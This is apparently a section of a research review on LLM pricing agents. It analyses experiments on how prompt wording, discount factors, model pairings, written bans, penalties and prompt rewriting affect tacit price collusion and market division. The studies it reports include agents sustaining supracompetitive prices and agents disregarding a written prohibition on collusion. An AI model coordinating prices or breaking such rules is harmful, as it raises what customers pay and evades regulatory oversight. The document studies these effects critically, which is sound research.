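In the comparisons above, the firms in a market shared a prompt and nearly always a model. Competing firms would normally choose their own. Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold with unequal demand and with different pricing agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied differences between firms in more detail and found that several lower prices.

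They used the logit market and, for most experiments, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each pairing ten times. A run ended once the firms' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

One of the differences was patience, which Keppo and colleagues set by telling the agent to maximize discounted profit and giving it a discount factor, the δ of the earlier calculations. A patient agent has a δ of 0.95. A myopic agent has a δ of 0, so future rounds have no weight. The rest of the prompt stays the same. Changing δ changes the agent's goal, whereas the goal under both P1 and P2 is long-run profit. A myopic agent that sets lower prices may therefore be following its instructions.

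In another experiment both agents were patient, but one did not see its rival's past prices. Keppo and colleagues repeated these experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs for each. The average prices were:

| Pair of agents | DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Both patient, one without the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |

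The DeepSeek results closely match the theory at the extremes. Two patient agents came within about 6 percent of the joint-monopoly price, and two myopic agents settled at the Nash price, so changing a single number in the prompt moved prices by 22 percent.

The mixed pair is harder to interpret. The standard threat of punishment can't stop a myopic firm from undercutting, yet prices ended 10 percent above Nash. Keppo and colleagues treat this as weakened collusion, but it could also be ordinary price leadership. If the patient firm holds one price and the myopic firm always chooses its best reply, the patient firm does best at about 1.64, because its rival then charges about 1.55 instead of the lower Nash price. Both earn more than at Nash. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic one about 1.60. Price leadership could therefore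 explain most of the increase in that run without any mutual restraint.

GPT-5-mini responded to patience in the same direction but moved its prices too far both up and down. When two firms both charge 2.31, each earns about 24 a round, barely more than at the Nash price. This pair scores about 1.9 on the collusion index by price but only about 0.14 by profit.

The myopic pair made the opposite mistake. At a price of 1.05, each firm earns about 2.3 a round, and either could earn about 7.9 by raising its price to 1.33. An agent with a δ of 0 cares only about the current round, so it should have done so. GPT-5-mini seems instead to have treated a δ of 0 as a reason to compete as hard as possible. It did respond strongly to the prompt, but that is poor evidence that the agents were weighing present against future profit.

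Keppo and colleagues also paired different models, with both agents patient. They kept the wording fixed, so these experiments show how differences between models affect prices, but not whether P1 would still lead to higher prices than P2 in a mixed pair.

When the 32-billion-parameter agent faced a 14-billion-parameter version, the average price was 1.78, almost the same as for two large models, but the agents took about 458 rounds to reach it instead of 195. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model held a fairly steady price from early on, while the smaller one experimented before aligning its price with the larger model's.

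Pairing the large model with a trained Q-learning program had a stronger effect. Prices never met the stopping rule within 1,000 rounds, whether or not the program continued to learn. Keppo and colleagues report prices 2 percent above Nash when the program had stopped learning and 8 percent above when it was still learning. They conclude that mixing the two kinds of algorithm prevents sustained coordination.

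These percentages understate how much customers paid. For pairs that never converged, Keppo and colleagues use the lower of the two prices in round 1,000, and for the other pairs they use the average. With the program that kept learning, this lower price averaged 1.58. That is as high as the average price for the pair with unequal access to past prices, which they rate as more collusive. Customers could still be paying well above the Nash price even when the two firms did not settle on a common price.

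A similar problem affects their results for larger markets. With three patient agents, the average price was 2.00, which they report as 36 percent above the competitive level. With five, they report only 3 percent and conclude that collusion fails. Both percentages use the two-firm Nash price of about 1.47, but the Nash price falls as firms enter, to about 1.37 with three firms and 1.31 with five. The average price with three agents was therefore 46 percent above the three-firm Nash price and exactly at the three-firm joint-monopoly price. Even the lowest price in the five-firm market was about 15 percent above the five-firm Nash price.

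## Why would wording change how agents coordinate?

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both set higher prices with P1 than with P2, although both prompts give long-run profit as the goal. P2 states that a lower price than the rival's usually sells more. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with P1 whether this is true, the agents consistently answered yes, so P2 seems to change how agents use a fact they already have rather than giving them new information.

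Wording could affect coordination in several ways. Agents may keep prices high because they expect retaliation, or because they do retaliate. The wording may give them a different goal, or make one outcome seem more natural than another. Firms that use the same model may also share a tendency to price high, whatever their rivals do.

### Warnings about price wars

In the 42 runs with P1 and P2, GPT-4 agents wrote plans containing 88,419 sentences. Only 239 of these sentences mention a price war, fewer than one for every hundred plans. Fish and colleagues compared the 239 with short reference sentences about avoiding or starting a price war, and 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one. Agents with P1 wrote about 60 percent of those 221 sentences, compared with 49 percent of all sentences.

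These counts show that agents with P1 write about avoiding price wars more often, but not that such thoughts raise prices. The reasons that a model writes down may also differ from whatever determines its answer. Fish and colleagues therefore changed the agents' notes and observed the next price. They call this method implantation, and it has four steps:

1. Take a finished run and restore it to the point just before one of rounds 2 to 13.
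2. Replace one agent's plans with a single sentence about price wars, and erase its insights.
3. Let the agent set its price for that round, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.
4. Compare this price with the one the agent set in the original run.

The researchers used three sentences from plans written with P1, one of which begins "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". Across 3,024 comparisons (three sentences, 42 runs, two agents and twelve rounds), prices rose by 0.039 on average. When they repeated the procedure with four sentences about undercutting the competitor, prices fell by 0.038 across 4,032 comparisons.

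Erasing the insights could have changed prices by itself, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge. But they erased the insights in both experiments, and prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the sentences must have mattered. Any effect of the erasing itself cancels out in the difference between the two effects, which is 0.077.

| Prompt | Effect of a price-war warning | Effect of an undercutting note | Difference |
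|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | +0.020 | −0.050 | 0.070 |
| P2 | +0.058 | −0.025 | 0.083 |
| Both | +0.039 | −0.038 | 0.077 |

The warnings had less effect on agents with P1, and the undercutting notes had less effect on agents with P2. Fish and colleagues conclude that P1 already disposes agents to avoid price wars and P2 already disposes them to undercut. The last column supports this. The difference between prices with the warnings and prices with the undercutting notes was similar for both prompts, but the original prices were closer to those with the warnings under P1 and closer to those with the undercutting notes under P2.

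The effects are small compared with the gap between the prompts. With P2, GPT-4's average price in the last 50 rounds was 1.689. Using the joint-monopoly price of 1.925 as a rough figure for P1 gives a gap of about 0.24, and a warning changed the prices of agents with P2 by about a quarter of that. For DeepSeek-V3.1, Garra reports averages of 1.730 and 1.398 in the runs without a currency factor, a gap of 0.33. But implantation measures a single price early in a run. A small change could grow over hundreds of rounds, because each agent reads its own earlier prices and its rival's before setting a new one.

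It is also unclear whether the warnings worked through fear of retaliation. All three sentences combine a reason (the risk of a price war) with advice (not to cut prices much). An agent that followed the advice would set a higher price even if it expected no reaction from its rival. Researchers could separate the two by implanting a prediction without advice (for example, that the competitor will match any price cut) and advice without a reason.

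Another of Fish and colleagues' experiments fits the price-war account less well. They rewrote P2 to say that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. A firm that follows this instruction should worry less about a future price war. In 12 runs, however, the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars as plans written with P2, and slightly more likely than plans written with P1. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as with P2, so more talk of price wars did not bring prices closer to the P1 level. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future made the agents think about it more, which offset the instruction to give it less weight, but the experiment can't separate these two effects.

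Since so few sentences mention price wars, Fish and colleagues also sorted the 88,419 sentences by meaning into 20 clusters and had GPT-4o write a short label for each. The cluster most typical of P2 is about continuing to undercut the competitor, and the one most typical of P1 is about keeping prices in a range that has proved profitable. More generally, agents with P2 wrote more about exploring and undercutting, and agents with P1 wrote more about sustaining prices and reacting to the competitor. Some plans could not affect prices, such as those in a cluster about reducing production costs, which the agents had no way to do.

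Garra found a similar contrast in DeepSeek-V3.1's plans, where the language about cooperation was much more explicit. The cluster most typical of P1 contains phrases about cooperative pricing, stability and mutual optimisation, and was almost nine times as common with P1 as with P2. The clusters most typical of P2 are about testing prices and maintaining sales volume. The DeepSeek agents also wrote 1,610 sentences about price wars, nearly seven times as many as the GPT-4 agents. Agents given P1 wrote 73.5 percent of the sentences about avoiding a price war, while agents given P2 wrote 69.7 percent of those about starting one, a category that includes preparing for a price war or responding aggressively.

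Some of this contrast is expected, because agents tend to repeat their instructions. P2 mentions exploration, aggressive options and lower prices, so plans that mention them may only echo the prompt. Garra did not implant any notes, so his counts can't show whether the plans affected prices. For GPT-4, implantation shows that the notes do affect prices, at least in early rounds.

### Do the agents reward and punish each other?

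An agent's fear of a price war is justified only if its rival really does respond to price cuts. Both Fish and colleagues and Garra looked for such responses with the same regression:

price now = constant + a · own last price + b · rival's last price + error

The constant differs for each firm in each run, so the regression measures how prices move within a run rather than why prices differ between runs. A positive b means that an agent tends to lower its price after its rival's price was low and raise it after its rival's price was high. A large a means that prices change slowly, so a reaction lasts several rounds.

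The main regressions use 2,100 pairs of consecutive rounds for each prompt, from rounds 101 to 300 of 21 runs. Garra also used earlier rounds, because DeepSeek-V3.1's prices often settled by about round 150.

| Model and rounds | a with P1 | a with P2 | b with P1 | b with P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 101–300 | 0.484 | 0.280 | 0.103 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 101–300 | 0.919 | 0.829 | 0.077 | 0.165 |
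| DeepSeek-V3.1, 101–150 | 0.856 | 0.672 | 0.121 | 0.317 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 2–150 | 0.610 | 0.269 | 0.329 | 0.526 |

GPT-4 agents responded more to their rival, and for longer, with P1. Fish and colleagues read this as a stronger scheme of reward and punishment, which would explain why P1 led to higher prices. P1 also led to higher prices with DeepSeek-V3.1, but in all three sets of rounds, those agents responded more in the next round with P2 than with P1.

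The difference in b between the prompts is uncertain for each model. The published standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.09 for GPT-4 and about the same for DeepSeek-V3.1 in rounds 101 to 300. The contrast between the two models is harder to attribute to chance (p of about 0.02), so P1 probably affects responsiveness differently in the two models.

This reversal is a problem for the idea that P1 raises prices by making agents punish more strongly. If that were the general explanation, DeepSeek-V3.1 should have had higher prices with P2. Slow responses can add up, so the response in the next round may be the wrong measure of punishment. If a rival lowers its price permanently, the regression implies that an agent eventually follows by b/(1 − a) of the cut. For DeepSeek-V3.1 in rounds 101 to 300, this is about 95 percent with either prompt, though agents with P2 get there faster. These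 estimates are rough, because a small error in a changes them a lot when a is close to 1, but they don't suggest that P1 makes DeepSeek-V3.1 punish more.

GPT-4 agents' measured response to a rival's price is too weak to deter undercutting. With P1, an agent eventually matches about 20 percent of a rival's lasting price cut. Suppose both firms charge 1.925 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.66. The other would eventually come down to about 1.87, and the firm that cut first would still earn about 39 a round, up from 33.75. The agents might react more strongly to a large cut than to the ordinary price movements in the regression, but the regression can't show whether they do.

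A positive b can also arise without reward or punishment. In the logit market, a firm that cares only about the current round should lower its price when its rival does, because it would otherwise lose too many customers. Around the Nash price, its best reply falls by about 0.42 for each 1.00 that the rival's price falls. A firm that chose its best reply to the rival's last price would therefore have a b of about 0.4, four times GPT-4's value with P1. Two agents that approach the same price level as they learn would also produce a positive b, even if they ignored each other.

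Fish and colleagues provide better evidence of a response in 21 runs that paired an agent using P1 with one using P2. The agents with P1 set lower prices than they did against another agent with P1. Since the experimenters chose which rival each agent faced, the rival must have caused the difference. But the agents with P2 still charged less and earned more than their partners. If the agents with P1 were punishing them for undercutting, the punishment did not remove that advantage.

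With both models, a is higher under P1, so agents change their prices more slowly. This suggests the simpler explanation that P1 discourages experimentation. Testing a lower price can reduce a firm's profit for a round or more, and P1 warns against actions that undermine profitability. P2 encourages risky tests and tells the agent to settle on a strategy only when it is confident that no other earns more. An agent with P1 might therefore stay at the first high price that earns a good profit, much as the Q-learning programs did.

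Slow price changes alone don't explain why agents settle at a high price rather than a low one. Researchers could test this by starting otherwise identical runs from low or high price histories. If P1 mainly makes agents keep their current prices, agents that start low should stay low for longer under P1 than under P2. To test for punishment, researchers could force one firm to cut its price and, in a separate run, to raise it. A rival that punishes undercutting should respond to the cut with a price below its ordinary best reply, and should not start a price war after the increase.

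### A different goal

The competitive prompt in Jain and Kiran's experiment tells the agent to maximize profit "by outperforming your competitor, Firm B". An agent could treat profit as the goal and competition as the means, or it could aim to earn more than its rival, which would make it behave very differently.

Take two identical Cournot firms that produce q₁ and q₂. The market price P falls by 1 for each extra unit, and each unit costs c. Firm 1's lead over firm 2 is

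(P − c) · q₁ − (P − c) · q₂ = (P − c) · (q₁ − q₂).

Firm 1 maximizes its lead where (P − c) − (q₁ − q₂) = 0. Identical firms choose the same quantity (q₁ = q₂), so P = c.

Two firms that each try to earn more than the other therefore sell at cost and make no profit. In the quantity game from the beginning, where the price is 13 minus total output and each unit costs 1, each firm makes 6 units instead of the Nash quantity of 4, and the price falls from 5 to 1. Making 6 units gives a firm the largest profit lead whatever its rival does. If the rival stays at 4, the firm's own profit drops from 16 to 12, but its rival's drops from 16 to 8, so the firm leads by 4.

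Such firms also cannot both gain by coordinating, because any increase in one firm's lead reduces the other's by the same amount. Threats and patience, which can sustain a high price between firms that want profit, therefore have no role here.

The same reasoning applies to market division. Once the firms in the earlier example have split the two products completely, a firm that wants profit does best by making 22.5 units of its rival's product. A firm that wants to beat its rival would make 45 units instead. That would push the price down to the cost of 10 a unit, so the firm would earn nothing on those units, but its rival would lose its entire profit of 2,025.

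When costs are unequal, firms that try to beat each other split the market only partially. If each firm's weaker product costs 70 a unit instead of 10, two firms that want profit divide the market completely without coordinating, but two that want to beat each other would still make 15 units of their weaker product, because their loss on it is smaller than the harm to their rival. Jain and Kiran likewise report a complete split under the efficiency-oriented prompt and partial specialisation under the competitive one. Agents could therefore produce this pattern by following their instructions, without any change in how well they coordinate. The similarity doesn't prove that Jain and Kiran's agents were maximizing their lead, because their firms' costs are unknown.

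Jain and Kiran's agents could not see their rival's profit, so they could not directly observe their lead. But they could calculate their market share from past quantities, and the competitive prompt also told them to capture market share.

A weaker version of this explanation might apply to P2. The prompt keeps profit as the goal but mentions that lower prices sell more, which could lead an agent to value sales for their own sake. Garra's results with DeepSeek-V3.1 fit this idea, since the average price with P2 was 1.398, below the Nash price of 1.473. Two firms that both charge 1.398 earn about 19 each, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price, and either could earn more by raising its price. Concern for volume can explain a price that low, but fear of a price war can't, and the agents often discussed volume in the plans they wrote with P2. GPT-4's prices stayed above Nash with P2, so if this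 explanation is right, the same wording must have shifted GPT-4's goal much less.

Stating the goal as a formula would help test whether competitive wording changes agents' goal. One group would be told to maximize their own profit, and another to maximize their own profit minus their rival's. Both groups would read neutral language and see both firms' profits. A third group would read aggressive language but be told explicitly to maximize their own profit. If the second group behaved like agents with the competitive prompt and the third did not, the change of goal would explain the result. In the logit market, the predicted price when both firms maximize the difference between their own profit and their rival's is 1.25, well below the Nash price but still above cost.

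### What efficiency wording might do

Jain and Kiran suggest three reasons why efficiency-oriented wording could speed up market division. Their experiment compares only the outcomes of two prompts, so it doesn't test any of these reasons.

The first proposed explanation is that efficiency wording removes strategic uncertainty. An agent that wants to dominate a market has to choose between tactics, whereas for an agent that wants efficiency, the argument goes, dividing the market is the mathematically optimal solution. With equal costs, dividing the market is optimal for the firms' joint profit, but either firm would gain by entering the other's product market. So besides simplifying the decision, efficiency wording would have to make the agent think about joint profit or expect its rival to stay in one product too.

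Researchers could test this without simulating a whole market by giving an agent the same market history many times with each prompt and comparing the quantities it chooses. If efficiency wording reduces uncertainty, those quantities should vary less. Researchers could also ask the agent to predict its rival's next quantities. If it predicts specialisation more often with the efficiency-oriented prompt, the wording has changed its predictions about its rival as well as its own objective.

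Another suggestion is that the word "efficiency" may call up patterns from the training data. Language models learn from business texts, economic models and case studies, many of which present specialisation and cooperation as efficient. This explanation is plausible, and experiments with GPT-4o by Lu, Dhanda and colleagues show that further training on simple games can change a model's pricing. But as Fish and colleagues point out, linking a particular answer to particular training documents is an unsolved problem. They also mention that models may learn anticompetitive pricing from public documents about antitrust, including court cases and papers like their own.

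To test whether the agents' associations with business terms matter, researchers could present the same payoffs as an abstract game, with no mention of firms, products or efficiency. If the agents then divide the "market" just as quickly, they don't need those associations to do so. Researchers could test this more directly by further training one copy of a model on texts that praise specialisation and another on texts that praise head-to-head competition, then comparing how strongly efficiency wording affects each copy.

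Jain and Kiran also write that efficiency wording "enables clearer communication between agents". Their agents exchange no messages and see only market data, so this can only mean that each agent's behaviour is steadier and easier for the other to interpret. For example, a firm has reason to specialise in product B if its rival makes only product A for several rounds, but not if the rival keeps changing its quantities.

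Evidence from pricing agents gives this idea some indirect support. DeepSeek-V3.1's prices were steadier and higher with P1. In experiments that paired a larger DeepSeek-R1 model with a smaller one, Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as an anchor for the high price and the smaller one as a follower. They conclude that a difference in size can even reinforce collusion, although these pairs took more than twice as long to reach a common price as two large models did. But steadiness could also result from coordination, since two agents already earning high profits have little reason to change their prices.

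Researchers could separate cause from effect by replacing one firm with a recording of the quantities an earlier agent chose. An agent with a fixed prompt would play against recordings from runs with either the efficiency-oriented or the competitive prompt. A second pair of recordings would match each other in average quantities but differ in how much they vary. If the agent specialises sooner against the steadier recording, readable behaviour helps it specialise. If only the average quantities matter, the agent is adapting to what its rival produces.

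### A shared model that leans toward high prices

The explanations so far treat each agent as a separate decision-maker. Two firms can also reach high prices because they both ask the same model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this case in a mathematical model of two sellers, without running any pricing agents.

Two quantities describe the shared language model: its propensity, which is its internal bias toward recommending high prices, and its output fidelity, which is how closely its recommendations follow that bias. The model's developer periodically retrains it on the sellers' results, which changes the propensity.

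A simplified example with the logit market shows how this can raise prices. Suppose that in each round the model leans toward either the joint-monopoly price (high) or the Nash price (low). The propensity is the probability that it leans high. Each seller then receives its own recommendation, and the output fidelity is the probability that this recommendation matches the lean. Each seller earns 33.75 if both price high and 22.3 if both price low. If only one prices low, it earns 36.8 and the other earns 11.8.

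A seller earns more by pricing low, whatever the other seller does. But retraining compares the average profit after high recommendations with the average profit after low ones, and the two sellers usually receive the same recommendation. When one seller prices high, the other therefore tends to price high too, and retraining attributes the resulting profit to the recommendation.

| Propensity | Output fidelity | Average profit after a high recommendation | Average profit after a low recommendation |
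|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 24.5 | 28.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 29.8 | 24.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 19.6 | 23.8 |
| Any value between 0 and 1 | 1 | 33.75 | 22.3 |

If retraining moves the model toward the recommendation that earned more, the propensity falls in the first and third rows and rises in the second and fourth. With a fidelity below about 0.80, low recommendations always earn more, so the model ends up recommending competitive prices. With a fidelity of 0.9, the propensity moves toward 0.95 if it starts above about 0.13 and toward zero if it starts lower.

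Cao and Hu prove that, in their model, competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome when output fidelity is below a critical level. Above that level, both competitive and collusive pricing are stable, and the language model's initial preference determines which one occurs. With perfect fidelity, the sellers end up fully colluding unless the initial preference is at one of its extremes. When pricing is collusive but fidelity is imperfect, the language model still occasionally recommends a low price, which makes the pricing look less suspicious.

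Cao and Hu conclude that infrequent retraining, which developers may choose to save computing costs, also makes collusion more likely to persist. If the developer collects more results before each update, chance has less influence on the direction of the change. A model that starts on the collusive side of the dividing line is then less likely to cross to the competitive side.

In the later version of their paper, more cautiously titled *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu attribute the high prices to correlated recommendations combined with updates based on the sellers' feedback. This matches the example above, in which neither seller threatens or even reacts to the other. Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) obtain a related result in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*. In their model, firms predict what each customer will pay, and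 consumers are worse off when the firms' algorithms are more strongly correlated.

Cao and Hu's theory has two parameters, a model's propensity to recommend high prices and its output fidelity. Prompts are not a parameter, but their wording could affect both. A phrase like P1's warning against undermining profitability could raise that propensity. Instructions that make a model's answers more consistent could raise its output fidelity, and Cao and Hu find that settings chosen for robustness and reproducibility can lead to collusion. If many sellers used the same model, their recommendations would be even more alike if they also used the same prompt.

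The full theory can't explain the results with P1 and P2, because nobody retrained the models during the runs. Fish and colleagues also kept their agents' queries from being used to train the models. That leaves the simpler possibility that the models already tend to set high prices and that wording strengthens or weakens this tendency. The unprofitably high prices that patient GPT-5-mini agents set in Keppo and colleagues' market are consistent with such a tendency.

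A fixed preference for higher prices does not fully explain GPT-4's behaviour, however. Agents with P1 lowered their prices when they faced an agent with P2, so their prices depended partly on the rival. They still charged more than that rival, which is consistent with some built-in preference for higher prices alongside the response to the rival.

Experiments that mix models have given little guidance so far. A larger and a smaller DeepSeek-R1 model reached nearly the same price as two copies of the larger one, but related models may share a tendency to set high prices. A better test would pair each agent with a scripted firm that always charges the Nash price of 1.473. If an agent with P1 only tends toward high prices, it would stay well above that price and lose profit. If it keeps prices high because it expects its rival to cooperate or retaliate, it would lower them once it learned that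 this rival does neither.

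## Can instructions or rules about prompts prevent coordination?

An instruction not to collude can have a large effect or almost none, even with the same model. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents in a pricing game to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini agents in a quantity game a written ban on collusion, the agents divided the market slightly more than agents without the ban did.

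### Opposite results with the same model

The instruction in the pricing game told agents to avoid collusion but not how. Keppo and colleagues ran each pairing five times with it, in the logit market where the Nash price is 1.473. The average prices were:

| Pair of GPT-5-mini agents | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| One patient, one myopic | 2.00 | 1.05 |
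| Both myopic | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Both patient, one without the rival's past prices | 2.09 | 1.44 |

For two patient agents, the instruction lowered prices by 1.27, while the standard deviation between runs was only 0.03 to 0.04. That effect is far too large to be chance, even with only five runs.

At a price of 1.04, however, each firm earns about a tenth of what it would at the Nash price, so the agents did not start to compete in the ordinary sense. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated the instruction as a reason to sell near cost, much as it treated a discount factor of 0. The myopic pair was already selling near cost without the instruction, so its results provide little evidence about whether the instruction works.

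Only the pair with unequal information ended near the Nash price. Keppo and colleagues found that hiding one firm's past prices from its rival lowered prices on its own, but combining it with the instruction led to higher prices than using the instruction alone. Perhaps an agent that can't see its rival's prices can't follow them down toward cost.

A firm has little reason to add such an instruction voluntarily. A firm that charges 1.04 can earn at most about 4 a round, even if it sells to every potential customer, whereas two patient agents without the instruction earned about 24 each. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that firms may lack the incentive and that authorities may be unable to verify what a prompt contains.

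Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a longer text in the market with two firms and two products. It prohibits coordinating quantities to restrict output, specialising in some products while leaving others to competitors, and limiting production to raise prices. It warns that authorities may monitor production decisions. It also tells the agent to compete independently and choose the quantities that maximise its own firm's profit.

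The team ran 90 markets with this text and 90 without it, and scored each from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The average score was 3.02 with the ban and 3.10 without it. Of the markets with the ban, 44 percent were scored as severe, compared with 50 percent of those without it. The paper contains no significance test for this comparison, but the published means and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.6 for the difference in average scores. They also make it unlikely that the ban lowered the average score by more than about 0.4.

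The average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5-mini agents and fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast agents. In the other four configurations, it changed by 0.2 or less. Each average comes from only 15 runs, and there were six comparisons, so even the two larger changes could be due to chance.

The choice of model can't fully explain the conflict, since both experiments include GPT-5-mini. The games differ in how easily an agent can tell what compliance requires. An agent that sets one price can lower it to avoid colluding. In the quantity game, an agent has to divide at most 100 units between two products, and the ban requires it both to produce enough and not to specialise. But when costs are unequal, even competing firms would specialise to some extent, and the ban doesn't specify where ordinary specialisation ends and market division begins.

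The team's score ignores prices, so it could also miss an effect. An agent might respond to the ban by making more of its own product without returning to the other one. Customers would then pay less, but the score would stay the same or rise. The main results omit prices and consumer surplus but include total profit, which was 4 percent lower with the ban (p ≈ 0.06). Higher output could explain that, but so could other changes.

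A conflict between the ban and the profit goal is a less convincing explanation. After a complete split, a firm gains for one round by entering the market for its rival's product, so agents that stayed out gave up a short-term gain as well as breaking an explicit rule.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably constrain agents under pressure to optimise. Their evidence supports this only for one text in one game. Keppo and colleagues' patient agents also had a profit goal, yet they gave up nine-tenths of the Nash profit after a simple instruction. Researchers could investigate the difference by testing the list of prohibitions in the pricing game and the simple instruction in the quantity game. They would need to use the same model throughout and report what customers pay.

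### Changing profits instead of instructions

Garra compared a warning with two measures that change the market itself: a hidden penalty for high prices and a third seller that set its prices at random. The warning told agents that the market was monitored but left their profits unchanged. He used DeepSeek-V3.1 in the logit market, with seven runs for each combination of prompt and measure.

| Measure | Average price, P1 | Average price, P2 | Price index, P1 | Price index, P2 | Runs above Nash, P1 | Runs above Nash, P2 |
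|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 0.569 | −0.166 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 0.242 | −0.044 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.508 | 1.432 | 0.080 | −0.091 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | 1.290 | −0.367 | −0.571 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The index in the last row uses a lower Nash price, about 1.38, because a third seller makes the market more competitive.

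With the warning, P1 prices were lower, but six of the seven runs still ended above the Nash price. P2 prices were slightly higher with the warning than without it. The warning may have moved both groups toward the competitive price, or the P2 increase may be due to chance.

Garra points out that the difference between P1 and P2 is no longer statistically significant with the warning, but seven runs per prompt are too few to show whether the warning made agents less sensitive to wording. The gap in average price is 0.13 with the warning, and the published p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.36, which includes the original gap of 0.33.

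The hidden penalty works without any message to the agents. In each round, the simulation takes these steps:

1. It compares the average market price with the Nash and joint-monopoly prices. The higher the price, the higher the assumed probability of detection.
2. It adds each firm's overcharge above the Nash price to a running total of damages.
3. It multiplies this total by the probability of detection and subtracts the result from the firm's profit.
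4. It shows the agent only the profit that remains.

Garra took the idea from a 2005 cartel model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

With the penalty, P1 prices ended only about 2 percent above the Nash price, and the firms were losing just under 5 percent of their gross profit to the penalty. Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had recognised the regulator. The agents probably lowered their prices because high prices had become less profitable. If so, P1 does not make DeepSeek-V3.1 hold high prices regardless of profit.

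Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested penalties, but theirs were public. A program checked for specialisation, concentration and synchronised changes in output. Firms could receive a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and then a suspension from the market. They could regain good standing by making both products again. The average collusion score was 1.82, compared with 3.10 without any measure and 3.02 with the written ban. The score fell in all six model configurations, and 5.6 percent of the runs counted as severe.

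The fines were large enough to matter to a profit-maximizing firm. With costs of 40 and 50, each firm earns 356 more per round from a complete split than at the Nash equilibrium. The lowest fine takes 630 of its 1,800 profit, so a fine in a little over half of the rounds would cancel the gain. The program imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions across the 90 runs, and 81 runs had at least one warning or sanction.

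These results don't isolate the effect of the fines, because the agents also received new instructions. In each round, a notice in the prompt gave the firm's regulatory status, and the notice for firms under review or penalty included advice to diversify across products. This advice was far more specific than the written ban. Running the same notices without fines would show how much of the improvement came from the advice. Garra's penalty had no accompanying text, which suggests that lower profits alone can be enough, at least in a pricing game.

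The fines also targeted the same behaviour that the team used to score the runs, so the lower scores show that agents stopped doing what triggered the fines, but not that customers paid less. Total profit fell by 16 percent compared with the runs without any measure, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the fines themselves.

Garra's third seller had the largest effect on prices, although it drew each price at random from around 1.47, the Nash price for two firms, and did not try to undercut anyone. Adding it lowered the Nash price for the two agents by only about 0.09, but average P1 prices fell by about 0.40. The lower Nash price therefore explains less than a quarter of the drop. The unpredictable prices may also have made it harder for the agents to settle on a common level.

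Prices rose in Keppo and colleagues' market when a third patient DeepSeek-R1 agent joined, so adding a seller does not always lower prices. The models differ, but the comparison suggests the new seller's behaviour matters as well as the number of sellers. A third seller that always charges 1.47 would help separate the explanations, because it would add nearly the same competition without the randomness.

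Garra does not regard prices below the Nash level as an ideal target, and he notes that adding a seller is a far greater intervention in a market than monitoring or penalties. He finds measures that change incentives more practical than warnings alone. But a regulator that copied his penalty would have to know the Nash price, which Garra could calculate only because he had chosen the demand formula.

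### Prompts that another model rewrites

Rules about prompt wording are usually based on the assumption that a person wrote the prompt. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) instead let a language model rewrite part of the prompt. The study used OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Two agents each set the price of one product in a market that resembles the logit market but has customers whose sensitivity to price changes gradually. The fixed part of the prompt asks the agent to maximize profit and to explore a wide range of prices. A second part, which both agents share, starts without any advice. Tian then repeated the following procedure three times:

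1. Run the two agents in four different markets for 30 rounds each.
2. Give the rewriting model the shared guidance and the record of one agent in one market, including its prices, profits and notes, and ask for an improved version.
3. Pass the improved version on with the next record, until the model has used all eight.
4. Give the final version to both agents for the next set of runs.

Tian told the rewriting model to offer only general strategies, without specific prices or profits, and not to use the guidance to pass secret information. The model's goal was to maximize aggregate profit, but he did not tell it to make the agents collude.

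The agents already charged supracompetitive prices before any rewriting, and their total profit did not change significantly afterwards. Their prices became steadier, and the gap between each firm's profit and what it would earn under joint monopoly narrowed. That gap was significantly smaller after the third rewriting than at the start (p = 0.03).

Profits can move closer to the monopoly level without rising overall if the firms share them more evenly. Suppose each firm would earn 34 under joint monopoly. If one earns 40 and the other 20, their profits are on average 10 away from that level. If both earn 30, the total is the same, but the average distance is only 4. Tian's result is therefore evidence of steadier and more balanced coordination, not of higher total profit. The evidence is also fairly weak, because correcting for comparing three rewritten versions with the original would require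 a p-value below about 0.017.

Tian then tried the final guidance in four new markets with different demand. He reports that the agents again kept prices stable and above the competitive level, and concludes that the guidance contains general principles of coordination. He supports this with plots of prices and profits but no significance test. Agents without the guidance also priced above the competitive level, so the transfer result is mainly about price stability.

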